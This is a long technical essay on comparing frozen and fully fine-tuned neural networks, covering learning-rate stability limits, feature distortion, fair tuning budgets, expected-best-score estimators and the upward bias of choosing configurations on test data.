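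The largest eigenvalue of a Hessian H is the largest value of vᵀHv over all vectors v of length 1, or in other words the greatest curvature in any direction. A frozen network can move only in directions where the entries for the frozen weights are zero. An unfrozen network can move in all of those directions and in others as well, and the maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. So, at the same weights,

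largest eigenvalue, unfrozen ≥ largest eigenvalue, frozen

and therefore

stability limit, unfrozen ≤ stability limit, frozen

Unfreezing weights leaves the largest stable learning rate unchanged if the most sharply curved direction involves only weights that were already being trained. Otherwise the limit falls, which can happen even when the newly trained weights are no more sharply curved than the old ones. Suppose two weights each have a curvature of 1, and raising either one by 1 raises the other's gradient by 0.5. Training one of them alone is stable up to a learning rate of 2. If both are trained, the curvature is 1.5 in the direction where they move together equally, so the limit drops to about 1.33.

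This result concerns the highest stable learning rate, not the best one, and the two networks reach different weights once training begins. It still gives a reason to expect that a rate chosen for a frozen network will be too high for an unfrozen one.

### An example with two weights

Let the loss be L = ½(a² + 100b²), starting from a = 1 and b = 0.1, where it equals 1. The frozen model trains only a, and the unfrozen model trains both weights. The curvatures are 1 and 100, so the stability limit is 2 for the frozen model and 0.02 for the unfrozen one. After 100 steps the losses are:

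| Learning rate | Frozen | Unfrozen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | diverges |
| 0.0195 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.41 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies b by −9. The unfrozen model's loss rises from 1 to 41 after one step and to 3,281 after two, while the frozen model's loss settles at 0.50. At 0.01, the first step takes b to zero, and the unfrozen model has the lower loss, 0.07 compared with 0.57 for the frozen model.

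The unfrozen model has a lower loss than the frozen one at every learning rate below 0.02 and a higher loss at every rate above it. Tuning the rate can't help the frozen model catch up, because b is fixed and always contributes ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.50 to the loss. Lowering the rate prevents the divergence just as freezing b does, and gives a much lower loss, but someone who tried only 0.1 might conclude that b has to stay frozen. The learning-rate sweep on GPT-2 showed the same kind of reversal in test accuracy.

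### What changes under Adam and LoRA

GPT-2 and the satellite networks were trained with Adam or a close variant, not plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its usual size, so each weight effectively has its own learning rate, and the stability limit depends on the Hessian after this rescaling. If the rescaling is the same in both regimes, the submatrix argument still holds. Adam also averages recent gradients, which replaces the 2 in the limit with a larger constant (38 at the usual setting of 0.9), but in both regimes. In practice, the rescaling soon differs between regimes because it depends on each run's gradients, so the argument no longer guarantees which limit is lower.

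With Adam, training more weights also directly increases the size of the first update at a given learning rate. On that step, Adam moves every weight that has a nonzero gradient by almost exactly the learning rate, however small the gradient is. At a rate of 0.001, the 106,752 trained weights of the frozen GPT-2 together move 0.001 × √106,752, or about 0.33. Unfreezing the attention and feedforward layers adds about 85 million trained weights and raises the distance to about 9.2, 28 times as far.

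Even within one network, a single learning rate can be wrong for some layers. In *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned seven vision networks on five datasets and tested them on images from a different source, such as another hospital. They compared AdamW, a variant of Adam, with SGD (gradient descent on small batches). They tried six learning rates for each method, and the best one fell in the middle of the range. On images from the different source, SGD averaged 72.0% accuracy and AdamW 76.0%.

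In the newer networks, the first layer had much larger gradients than the others when fine-tuning began, so any single SGD learning rate trained that layer too much or the rest too little. When Kumar and colleagues froze the first layer, which holds less than 1% of the weights, accuracy with SGD rose to 76.7%. Accuracy with AdamW, which already takes smaller steps where gradients are large, rose only to 76.5%. Freezing therefore seems to have helped SGD mainly by solving a step-size problem, not because the layer had to keep its exact pretrained values.

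The submatrix argument does not cover LoRA, because the weights LoRA trains are not a subset of the old ones. In a version with one weight, w + ba, a loss with curvature λ in w has curvature λa² in b. The largest stable learning rate for b is therefore 100 times the one for w when a = 0.1, and one-hundredth of it when a = 10. Since this ratio depends on how the engineer scales the added matrices, LoRA's best learning rate has to be measured.

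### How a new output layer distorts pretrained features

Unfreezing can also do harm at a stable learning rate. A new task usually needs a new output layer, whose weights start out random or zero. Its early errors produce gradients in the pretrained layers too, even when the features those layers compute are fine. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, call the result feature distortion and prove that it occurs in a simple linear network.

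For example, suppose an input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has produced the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, which equals the correct output. The new output layer multiplies this feature by v, which starts at 0. In every training example x₂ is zero, so the training loss is lowest when v × b₁ = 1.

Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and raises v to 1, which gives the right output for any x₁ and x₂. Full fine-tuning raises v and b₁ together. If the steps are very small, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1, and training ends at v = 0.786 and b₁ = 1.272. Their product is 1, so the network fits the training examples. But b₂ is still 1, because no training example involved x₂. For an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the fine-tuned network therefore computes 0.786 instead of 1. A lower learning rate would not help, since the calculation already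 assumes very small steps.

Kumar and colleagues looked for the same effect in deep networks. In one of their tasks, Living-17, a network learns to classify animals and is then tested on unfamiliar kinds, such as polar bears after training on black bears. Fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. Their results give stronger evidence that the untrained output layer causes these shifts, because the distances fell to 0.0011 and 0.0009 when they trained that layer first and the whole network afterwards.

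### Remedies

Training the output layer first removes the problem in the small case. Fine-tuning then starts from v = 1, where the error is zero, so the weights do not change.

Another remedy is to give the output layer a higher learning rate than the backbone, the pretrained part of the network. If v learns ten times as fast as b₁, training ends at v = 0.957, and the network computes 0.957 for the unfamiliar input instead of 0.786.

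Warmup addresses instability instead. It starts training at a very low learning rate and raises it over the first steps, which keeps updates small while the output layer's errors are largest. But it slows the output layer and the backbone equally, so in the small case training would still end at 0.786.

Kumar and colleagues compared several remedies on Living-17, with three seeds per configuration:

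| Method | Familiar kinds | Unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 97.1% | 77.7% |
| Full, with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights | 97.1% | 80.0% |
| Full, with a tenfold rate for the output layer | 97.2% | 80.4% |
| Linear probing | 96.5% | 82.2% |
| Output layer first, then full | 97.8% | 82.6% |

Full fine-tuning is 4.5 points less accurate than linear probing on unfamiliar animals. Using separate learning rates recovers 2.7 of those points. Training the output layer first recovers all of them and also gives the best accuracy on familiar animals. The penalty does no better than separate rates, although it was tuned over 30 configurations and the other fine-tuning methods over six.

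A low backbone rate can also help stabilize training. Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, set it to 0.000001 for this reason when they fine-tuned vision networks to control simulated robots. Every network improved on its frozen version, but by very different amounts. CLIP, which was pretrained on captioned images, went from completing 56% of its tasks to 77%, while a transformer pretrained on labeled photographs went from 65% to 68%. A ranking of frozen networks can therefore fail to predict which one will be best after fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues also note that different networks need different hyperparameters, so their use of a single backbone rate may have affected the ranking after fine-tuning.

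### Where freezing wins after tuning

The best evidence for freezing comes from tests on data unlike the training data. Kumar and colleagues compared linear probing with full fine-tuning on six training tasks and ten shifted test sets. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on ordinary test data, compared with 82.9% for linear probing. On the shifted sets, linear probing averaged 66.2%, compared with 59.3% for full fine-tuning, and did better on eight of the ten.

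Poor tuning is unlikely to explain this. On every task except ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues tried six learning rates for full fine-tuning and chose the best rate and the stopping point on validation data. For linear probing, they tuned the strength of a penalty on large weights. They averaged three seeds per configuration and used the shifted data only for the final test. On ImageNet, they tried three learning rates for each method, with one run per setting. The two ranges did not overlap, running from 0.0001 to 0.001 for full fine-tuning and from 0.01 to 0.1 for linear probing.

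They also checked whether full fine-tuning had lost only because ordinary validation data poorly predicts performance on shifted data. When they chose settings on the shifted data itself, linear probing still led, by 67.1% to 61.3%. The order reversed only on satellite images from other continents, where full fine-tuning rose from 32.0% to 40.2% and overtook linear probing, at 37.1%.

Freezing has this advantage only when the test data differ enough from the training data and the pretrained features are good. The two exceptions among the ten test sets were designed to resemble the training data closely, and on one of them full fine-tuning scored 92.3%, compared with 82.7% for freezing. When Kumar and colleagues started from a weaker pretrained network on Living-17, full fine-tuning scored 71% on unfamiliar animals and freezing scored 66%.

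The evidence that freezing works better with little data is weaker, though there is a plausible reason to expect it. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, argue that training more weights on a small dataset can erase what the network learned in pretraining. Schindlegger and colleagues trained networks on small fractions of two satellite datasets, one of floods and one of burn scars. THOR can divide an image into patches of different sizes, here 4 or 16 pixels wide. They scored the networks by how well the predicted areas overlapped the true ones, with 100 as a perfect score, and averaged the scores over at least three seeds.

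| Task and network | Frozen, 5% of data | Unfrozen, 5% | Frozen, 50% | Unfrozen, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods, TerraMind | 82.0 | 81.3 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| Floods, THOR, 4-pixel patches | 86.4 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 89.9 |
| Floods, THOR, 16-pixel patches | 82.9 | 81.4 | 86.1 | 85.3 |
| Burn scars, TerraMind | 75.2 | 75.6 | 81.5 | 86.2 |
| Burn scars, THOR, 4-pixel patches | 76.4 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 82.7 |
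| Burn scars, THOR, 16-pixel patches | 70.3 | 70.0 | 79.6 | 81.3 |

The frozen network leads in four of the six rows with 5% of the data (13 flood images or 25 burn-scar images) and in two with 50%. That is the expected trend, but half of the gaps at 5% are smaller than one point, and the largest favors the unfrozen network. The frozen and unfrozen networks also each had one fixed starting learning rate, so the table can't show which would win after tuning.

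The same limitation applies to the other cases where their frozen networks did better. On methane leaks, a task with few labeled examples and an unfamiliar kind of sensor, both TerraMind and THOR did better frozen. On sea ice, frozen THOR scored 61.9 and unfrozen THOR 56.9 with 16-pixel patches, but with 4-pixel patches the scores were 64.2 and 87.3. Schindlegger and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning damages a network that processes the image too coarsely. Another possible explanation is that the learning rate of 0.00002 suited one patch size and not the other. The researchers ran each sea-ice configuration with a single seed, and they warn that how the data was divided may have affected the results.

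*A Guide to Robust Generalization* used small training sets and gave the backbone and the output layer separate learning rates, and full fine-tuning won by a wide margin. This is evidence against a general rule that freezing wins when data is scarce. However, few of the benchmark's networks were pretrained on deliberately distorted images. Those few took the top three places among the linear probes, but none ranked higher than ninth after full fine-tuning. Freezing again did best when the pretrained features already suited the test.

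## What it means to give two regimes equal tuning budgets

If frozen and unfrozen networks need different learning rates, each needs its own search, and the result of the comparison depends on how thorough each search was. Giving both regimes the same tuning budget helps keep the comparison fair, but a search uses several resources, and making one equal usually makes another unequal.

### Four things to make equal

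A researcher who wants equal budgets can equalize any of these:

- Configurations tried: both regimes get the same number of runs.
- Compute: both get the same number of processor-hours, however many runs that buys.
- Search range: both searches cover the plausible values of their settings equally well.
- Human effort: both get the same amount of expert attention, including the attention that earlier researchers gave them.

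Suppose a frozen run takes one hour and an unfrozen run takes three. The frozen regime has one setting to tune, its learning rate. The unfrozen regime has two, a rate for the backbone and a rate for the output layer.

| Rule | Frozen | Unfrozen |
|---|---|---|
| 12 configurations each | 12 runs, 12 hours | 12 runs, 36 hours |
| 36 hours each | 36 runs, 36 hours | 12 runs, 36 hours |
| Four values of every setting, in all combinations | 4 runs, 4 hours | 16 runs, 48 hours |

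Giving each regime 12 configurations is enough to test 12 values of the frozen regime's only setting, but not the 16 combinations in a four-by-four grid of the unfrozen regime's two settings. Giving both regimes equal hours instead allows three times as many frozen runs but still leaves the grid unfinished. Testing four values of each setting in both regimes takes 12 times as much compute for the unfrozen regime.

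How much compute freezing saves depends on where the trained weights are. For each layer, training computes an output, a gradient to pass back to the previous layer, and a gradient for the layer's own weights. These three steps take roughly equal compute. If all the trained weights come after the frozen layers, the program can skip both gradients in the frozen layers. Carstensen, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Frozen Layers*, measured the saving on a language model with 1.4 billion weights. When they trained as few layers as possible, each step took at most a quarter of the time and a third of the memory of full training.

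Lu and colleagues' frozen GPT-2 saves much less compute because it has a trained input layer in front of the frozen ones. Gradients still have to travel back through the whole network, so freezing saves at most about a third of the arithmetic. LoRA is similar, which fits the 25% drop in time per token that Hu and colleagues measured on GPT-3. By contrast, linear probing on stored features can test hundreds of configurations with less compute than one run of full fine-tuning.

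Full fine-tuning may also have more settings worth tuning. In *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameter Optimization for Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Models*, Liu and Wang (2021) searched over six: the learning rate, the length of warmup, the batch size, a penalty on large weights, and two rates of dropout, which randomly zeroes some of the network's internal numbers during training. The published recipe for Electra, one of their two networks, also lowers the learning rate layer by layer toward the input, but they left that setting out because their software did not support it. It does not apply to a linear probe. But LoRA adds its own settings, such as the rank and scale of the added matrices, so the unfrozen regime does not always have the larger space to search.

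Human effort is the hardest of the four to equalize, because much of it happens before the experiment begins. Liu and Wang compared a small grid of recommended settings with a random search over a somewhat wider range, and gave both the same running time, enough for about three or four trials. On Electra, the random search had lower validation accuracy on four of eight language tasks. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 82.2%, compared with 84.1% for the grid. The grid's values came from Electra's developers, and the time budget did not include their earlier experiments.

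Full fine-tuning of a popular network has the same kind of head start, while a new frozen method usually gets its inventor's close attention. Nobody can measure these two advantages on a common scale, but a researcher can limit new differences by fixing the hyperparameter ranges and the search method before the first run, then letting a program pick the configurations.

Frozen runs take less compute and might help to tune the unfrozen network. Carstensen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-style network and an image network many times, with different numbers of layers frozen. When they trained about 40% of the layers, the ranking of configurations was almost the same as when they trained all of them. This seems to conflict with the GPT-2 sweep, in which frozen and unfrozen networks did best at very different rates. But Carstensen and colleagues' frozen layers held random weights, and they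 trained far more than 0.1% of the network. Two rankings can also agree well over a whole grid and still disagree about the best few entries. Without a similar test on pretrained networks, the result does not justify carrying a learning rate from one regime to the other. If a researcher used frozen runs to narrow the unfrozen search, those runs would count toward the unfrozen regime's budget.

### Choosing and checking the search range

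Researchers usually search learning rates on a logarithmic scale, so each factor of ten gets the same share of the trials. They can give both regimes the same absolute range, or give each regime a range that spans the same multiples of its usual rate.

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of ELMo, a pretrained language network whose features feed a separate classifier. It drew 50 random configurations for each version, with learning rates from the same range of 0.000001 to 0.1. The best frozen run had a rate of 0.0008, and the best fine-tuned run had a rate of 0.000021, 38 times lower. A range from 0.0001 to 0.01, centered on the common default of 0.001, would have included the best frozen rate, but its minimum would have been almost five times higher than the best fine-tuned rate. The comparison would then have been unfair even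 though both versions had the same range.

A wider search range needs more trials to find a good learning rate. Suppose the good rates for a regime span one order of magnitude. If the search range spans five orders of magnitude and includes them, a random draw on a log scale has a one-in-five chance of landing among them, and five draws have a 67% chance of landing there at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). If the range spans only two orders of magnitude and still includes them, the chance for five draws rises to 97% (1 − 0.5⁵).

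Using multiples of the usual learning rate gives each regime a search range centered on its own usual rate. If the usual rates are 0.001 for frozen networks and 0.00002 for unfrozen ones, searching from a tenth to ten times the usual rate gives ranges of 0.0001 to 0.01 and 0.000002 to 0.0002. The drawback is that both ranges depend on the usual rates. A rate that worked on another dataset or with another batch size may be wrong for the current comparison, and a new method may not have a usual rate at all.

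With either kind of range, if the best value lies at the edge, a better one may lie outside, and the researcher should extend the range until the best value has worse scores on both sides. In the invented learning-rate table near the start, someone who tried only 0.001 and 0.0003 would see the frozen network lead by 71% to 66%, with both networks scoring best at 0.0003, the lower edge. Adding 0.0001 and 0.00003 puts both best rates inside the range, and the unfrozen network then leads by seven points.

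Extending the search range uses up budget, so both regimes should get extensions. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) budgeted for them in its comparison of optimizers. On each task, every optimizer got 12 initial configurations, six more to extend the range and five more as a final check. The two main optimizers, Muon and AdamW, ended with learning rates inside the range on all four tasks. A variant of Muon ended at the lowest learning rate and highest weight penalty searched on all four, so a wider search might have improved its scores.

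The check becomes less sensitive when it pools many settings. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) counted the trials in which at least one setting lay within 5% of either end of its range. If the ranges had been too narrow, such trials should have been more common among the best 10% than among all trials. The typical difference was only 0.1 percentage points. But for one algorithm, 85.2% of all trials and 85.4% of the best ones had some setting near an edge. With so many trials counted, the pooled check could easily miss a learning rate near its limit, so checking each setting separately would be more informative.

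### How the range can decide the winner

Even a careful search can support different conclusions, depending on which settings it covers. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* by repeating a well-known comparison of SGD and Adam on CIFAR-10. SGD was more accurate when they tuned the learning rates and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. They then also tuned ε, a constant that Adam adds to its estimate of a gradient's usual size before dividing by the sum, and the two optimizers were about equally accurate.

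Cooper and colleagues point out that testing for statistical significance does not prevent this problem. A significance test measures how much scores vary between runs, but the disagreement came from the choice of range.

The role of ε helps explain the reversal. When ε is much larger than the gradients, Adam divides every gradient by nearly the same number and behaves like SGD with momentum (a running average of recent gradients). In a later experiment, Cooper and colleagues searched values of ε between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². The wider range therefore included settings that made Adam nearly equivalent to SGD with momentum, the optimizer it was being compared with.

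If the unfrozen regime's search range includes a backbone learning rate of zero, it contains the frozen regime, so after a complete search it must do at least as well on validation data. The informative results are how much it gains and how many trials it needs. If the range leaves out very low backbone learning rates, the unfrozen regime can do worse than the frozen one.

To guard against misleading conclusions, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that can choose any search range and repeat the search as often as it likes within a time limit. A conclusion is safe only if the demon could not have produced the opposite one. They prove that a form of random search meets this standard. The researcher runs many trials, splits them into groups, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. The proof assumes a limit on how much the allowed ranges can differ.

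In practice they used a looser version. They ran each optimizer 200 times and drew 10,000 small random samples from those runs. 78.8% of the samples supported the conclusion that SGD did not beat Adam. That was enough to accept the conclusion if they required 75% agreement, but at 80% they could conclude nothing.

The defense still depends on someone deciding which ranges are reasonable. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022), which also found that the comparison between SGD and Adam depends on the learning rate, acknowledges that a search space is itself a choice. It argues that choosing bounds is more principled than choosing individual points because bounds make a researcher's assumptions explicit and open to challenge. That is a good reason to publish the ranges, but the result still depends on them. If two defensible ranges lead to different winners, a paper should report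 the results for both.

### The expected best score after k trials

Comparing the two regimes at a single tuning budget shows which performs better at that budget only. Dodge and colleagues proposed also estimating the result for every smaller budget from the scores the researcher already has.

Suppose a researcher has tried N random configurations and sorted their validation scores from lowest to highest, s₁ to s_N. Now imagine a smaller search that draws k of these scores at random, with repeats allowed. Its best score is no higher than sᵢ only if all k draws come from the lowest i scores, which has a probability of (i/N)ᵏ. Subtracting the probability that the best score is no higher than the one before gives the probability that it is exactly sᵢ:

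weight of sᵢ = (i/N)ᵏ − ((i − 1)/N)ᵏ

The expected best score is the sum of all the scores multiplied by their weights.

Take five invented frozen runs that scored 70, 70, 71, 71 and 72, and five unfrozen runs that scored 30, 40, 60, 74 and 78. For k = 2 the weights are 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36, so the unfrozen regime's expected best score is

0.04 × 30 + 0.12 × 40 + 0.20 × 60 + 0.28 × 74 + 0.36 × 78 = 66.8

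| Trials (k) | Frozen | Unfrozen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.8 | 56.4 |
| 2 | 71.2 | 66.8 |
| 3 | 71.4 | 71.6 |
| 4 | 71.6 | 74.0 |
| 5 | 71.7 | 75.4 |

The frozen regime is well ahead after one trial, but the unfrozen regime is narrowly ahead after three and clearly ahead after five. A paper that reported only the best scores, 72 and 78, would hide that most of the unfrozen runs did badly or only moderately well.

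The horizontal axis can also show total run time. Suppose an unfrozen run takes three hours and a frozen run takes one. Three unfrozen runs then take nine hours and have an expected best score of 71.6, while the frozen regime reaches an expected best score of 71.7 in five hours. The unfrozen regime needs four runs, or 12 hours, for its expected best score to pass 72, the highest score of any frozen run.

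*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) criticizes this estimator because it can draw the same run more than once. A real search of five configurations would not normally try the same one twice, and repeats reduce the chance of including the best score. The paper proves that the estimate is too low on average for any k above 1, unless all the scores are equal. Its alternative averages the best score over all groups of k different runs. In the example, this gives 71.3 for the frozen regime and 69.4 for the unfrozen one at k = 2, and 71.6 and 75.0 at k = 3.

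The correction matters because the bias is larger for the regime with more varied scores. At k = 3, the bias adds 0.2 points to the frozen regime's estimate and 3.4 to the unfrozen regime's, which turns a near tie into a clear lead. Tang and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated searches based on the results of two document classifiers. With 25 trials for each, the estimator on average ranked a simple network above an LSTM for budgets of 20 to 25 trials, although the LSTM was actually better at those budgets.

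Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) conceded in a reply, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, that their estimator was biased, but argued that it was still preferable. In their simulation, Tang and colleagues' unbiased estimator was right on average but varied more from sample to sample, so its typical error was larger. They then repeatedly drew samples of 15 to 30 from 100 real trials of each of two text classifiers, and the unbiased estimator picked the worse classifier more often than theirs did.

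This test covered one pair of classifiers and only the case where k equals the number of runs. In that case the unbiased estimate is the highest observed score, which depends heavily on luck. The reply therefore does not show that the original estimator is better at small k or for a regime that rarely scores well.

Having too few trials is a bigger problem than either formula. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) took two samples of 25 trials from the same data on document classifiers. The LSTM eventually overtook the simple network in only one of the samples, and both formulas gave the same wrong impression of certainty. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores, does not solve this. In Tang and colleagues' simulation, bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time contained it only about 70% of the time by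 k = 20.

Lourie and colleagues developed confidence bands that cover the whole curve at once. They bound the share of configurations that score below each level, then raise those bounds to the power k. They recommend plotting the median best score, because half of all searches would do better and half worse. To get a useful upper limit for a budget of k trials at 80% confidence, a researcher needs about 6.25 × k runs, or about 19 per regime for k = 3. The example's five runs per regime are too few even for k = 1, so its crossing point illustrates the method but would not be good evidence in a real comparison.

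### Evidence that budgets change rankings

Researchers noticed the effect of tuning budgets well before the recent work on freezing. In 2018 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom retuned several language models with an automated search and found that an ordinary LSTM outperformed newer designs. Dodge and colleagues note that this LSTM had 1,500 rounds of tuning. They reason that if a model wins with the smaller budget, giving it more tuning would not reverse the result, but if it wins with the larger budget, the cause could be the model, the budget or both. An unfrozen network that beats a frozen one after five tuning trials against 50 is therefore better evidence for unfreezing than one that wins after 50 trials against five.

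An earlier paper had found that frozen ELMo features worked better than fine-tuned ones. Dodge and colleagues tested both on judging whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, and also tested GloVe, a simple set of fixed word vectors.

| Features | Training time | Best validation accuracy in 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe only | 1,624 seconds | 87.6% |
| GloVe and frozen ELMo | 6,815 seconds | 91.4% |
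| GloVe and fine-tuned ELMo | 16,071 seconds | 92.2% |

GloVe had the highest expected score with less than two hours of tuning, frozen ELMo with about six hours to a day, and fine-tuned ELMo with a much larger budget, such as ten days. The earlier conclusion was right for a medium budget. At the listed training times, a day is enough for about 13 frozen runs or five fine-tuned ones. The exact budgets at which the ranking changes are uncertain, because Dodge and colleagues ran the fine-tuned version on a faster processor. On the same hardware, fine-tuned ELMo would probably have needed even longer to overtake frozen ELMo.

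Comparisons of optimizers show similar reversals. *Regime-Conditioned Evaluation in Multi-Context Bayesian Optimization* (Thomas, 2026) cites a 2020 finding by Sivaprasad and colleagues that optimizer rankings depend on the tuning budget, and that Adam was the most practical choice, particularly when the budget was small. Thomas found the same pattern among methods that choose which experiment to try next. On one set of drug-response data, a method that always picks the option with the best predicted result beat a more exploratory one after 50 trials but lost to it after 100.

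Omi and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence. They used nearly a million processor-hours to train 162,864 policies (networks that choose actions) on recorded data from robots, simulated bodies and video games. They compared ten algorithms on 114 datasets, with about 200 configurations for most pairs of algorithm and dataset. In a comparison on 49 datasets, the algorithms ranked differently after tuning than they had with their original code and published settings. Some of that change may come from differences in the code, because the researchers mostly used other implementations for the tuned runs.

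They recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. On tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot arm, most of the improvement in the best score came within that many trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. On the video games, the ranking mostly settled within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising. Someone comparing two regimes cares mainly about the ranking, so 50 trials may be too few for some tasks even when the best scores have stopped improving. The recommendation is also based on searches over many settings at once, so a regime with only a learning rate to tune could need far fewer trials.

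Omi and colleagues also compared the variation between configurations with the variation between seeds. Configurations varied more in 92% of 731 algorithm-dataset pairs, and in 83% after they removed outliers. Running more seeds on a poorly chosen configuration therefore only gives a more precise estimate of its poor performance. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so repeated runs become more valuable once the search has found a good region. Dividing compute between searching and repeating runs is a separate problem from dividing it between regimes.

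The study supports the general point that small searches give unstable rankings, but its trial counts are only a rough guide for fine-tuning because its policies were not pretrained networks and it did not compare frozen with unfrozen weights.

Akhtar and colleagues' benchmark of the optimizers Muon and AdamW shows that the choice of resource can decide which one wins, even when both try the same number of configurations. Muon needs extra computation to adjust the update to each weight matrix so that it has similar strength in every direction. They tuned Muon and AdamW with 23 configurations each on two small language models and two image tasks, then trained the chosen configurations with five seeds.

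| Muon's average validation loss during training, compared with AdamW's | Language models | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 3% to 4% lower | 17% to 22% lower |
| Same training time | 3% to 7% higher | 20% to 22% lower |

The Muon optimizer beat AdamW in every comparison when both got equal data, but AdamW won on language when both got equal time, because Muon's calculations took up more than half of its training time. A faster implementation of Muon could change that result. The meaning of "equal budget" is just as ambiguous when comparing frozen and unfrozen networks, since a frozen run can process more examples per hour.

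To measure the effect of smaller tuning budgets in the benchmark, Akhtar and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the 23 configurations and calculated how far the best of the first few fell short of the best of all 23. With one configuration, the average shortfall was 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. With five it was 1.7% and 0.4%, and with ten it was 0.7% and 0.1%. Muon lost more from light tuning, but each shortfall is relative to that optimizer's own best result, so Muon can still be ahead if its best result is better. Akhtar and colleagues also warn that equal numbers of configurations do not ensure equal coverage or equal tuning time.

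### Credit for needing little tuning

A reasonable objection to tuning methods thoroughly before comparing them is that tuning takes compute, and a method that works well without it is more useful to anyone who can do only a run or two. In the five-run example, every frozen configuration scored between 70 and 72, while three of the five unfrozen ones scored 60 or less. Comparing only the best scores leaves out this advantage of the frozen regime.

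Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025) make the argument more precisely in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* They say the real burden is having to tune again for each new task. If researchers could tune an algorithm once on a small problem and reuse the settings everywhere, it would effectively have no settings to tune.

Plotting each regime's score against its tuning budget answers most of this objection. The plot shows which regime does better with little tuning at its left end and which can reach the higher score at its right. Nobody has to decide in advance which of these matters more, because readers can compare the regimes at the budget they have. A single score that rewards both ease of tuning and accuracy can't show which of the two made a regime win.

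At k = 1, the curve gives the average score of a random configuration from the search range. It omits the common case of an engineer who has one run and uses a recommended setting. If the unfrozen regime's published default happened to be the configuration that scored 74, the curve's value of 56.4 would be far too low for that engineer. A paper should therefore show each regime's default score as a separate point.

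That point also has to come from a test on the task at hand, because published defaults can be poor. Kasimbeg and colleagues used eight varied tasks to test optimizers designed to need no learning rate, and the settings recommended in the literature did badly. They then searched for single configurations that worked across all eight tasks. Performance improved greatly, but the best of these optimizers still finished slightly behind a conventional variant of Adam tuned the same way. Because they chose and scored the configurations on the same tasks, the results may overstate how well such defaults would work on new ones.

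Lourie and colleagues note that any model tunes faster if its search space is small enough. A frozen regime that reaches its best score in two trials should therefore count as easier to tune only if the researcher chose both regimes' search spaces by the same rule, and did not narrow the frozen one around a value already known to work.

To judge whether two regimes had equal tuning budgets, readers need the search ranges, the number of trials and the compute used for each run. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that 10% reported the number of trials and 8% reported the search ranges. Li and colleagues' audit of 64 newer papers suggests such gaps are still common.

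## Choosing the learning rate and the stopping point on validation data

After a search, a researcher keeps the trained network with the best score for each regime. That score is partly luck, so on average it is higher than the network's true accuracy. If the researcher also reports that score as the result, the comparison is unfair whenever luck adds more to one regime than to the other. Researchers usually prevent this by choosing on validation data and reporting on test data. They disagree about how much harm skipping this step does, and a poor validation set can also lead to bad choices.

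### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a researcher tries ten configurations, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores them on 1,000 test items. The standard error of one score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 points, so some configurations will score around 79% and others around 81% although none is better. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score would be about 1.9 points too high. This error grows slowly as the researcher tries more configurations, with the 1.54 rising to 2.04 for 30 configurations and 2.51 for 100.

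This calculation assumes that the ten errors are independent, but they are correlated because the researcher uses the same 1,000 items every time. If those items happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together, which doesn't affect which configuration wins. Only the items on which the configurations disagree can affect that. Suppose all ten get the same 700 items right and the same 100 wrong, and each has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other 200 right. The average score is still 80%, but the standard deviation between configurations is only 0.71 points, and the best score is about 1.1 points too high. If only 50 items varied in this way instead of 200, the best score would be about 0.5 points too high.

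*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that modern image classifiers are very similar, and that this lets researchers reuse a test set for longer before the results become misleading. By the same reasoning, a regime whose models are less similar can gain an unfair advantage. Linear probes trained on the same stored features probably make similar mistakes, while the mistakes of fully fine-tuned networks can differ more. If the frozen configurations disagreed on 50 items and the unfrozen ones on 200, two equally good regimes would appear to differ by about half a point.

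Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the inflation in their own AutoML system, a program that tries many models on a table of data and keeps the best. It had beaten two established competitors on 57.1% of 513 datasets, but it chose its final model on the test set, while the competitors chose theirs on training data. It also ran for a median of 120 seconds under a nominal limit of 60.

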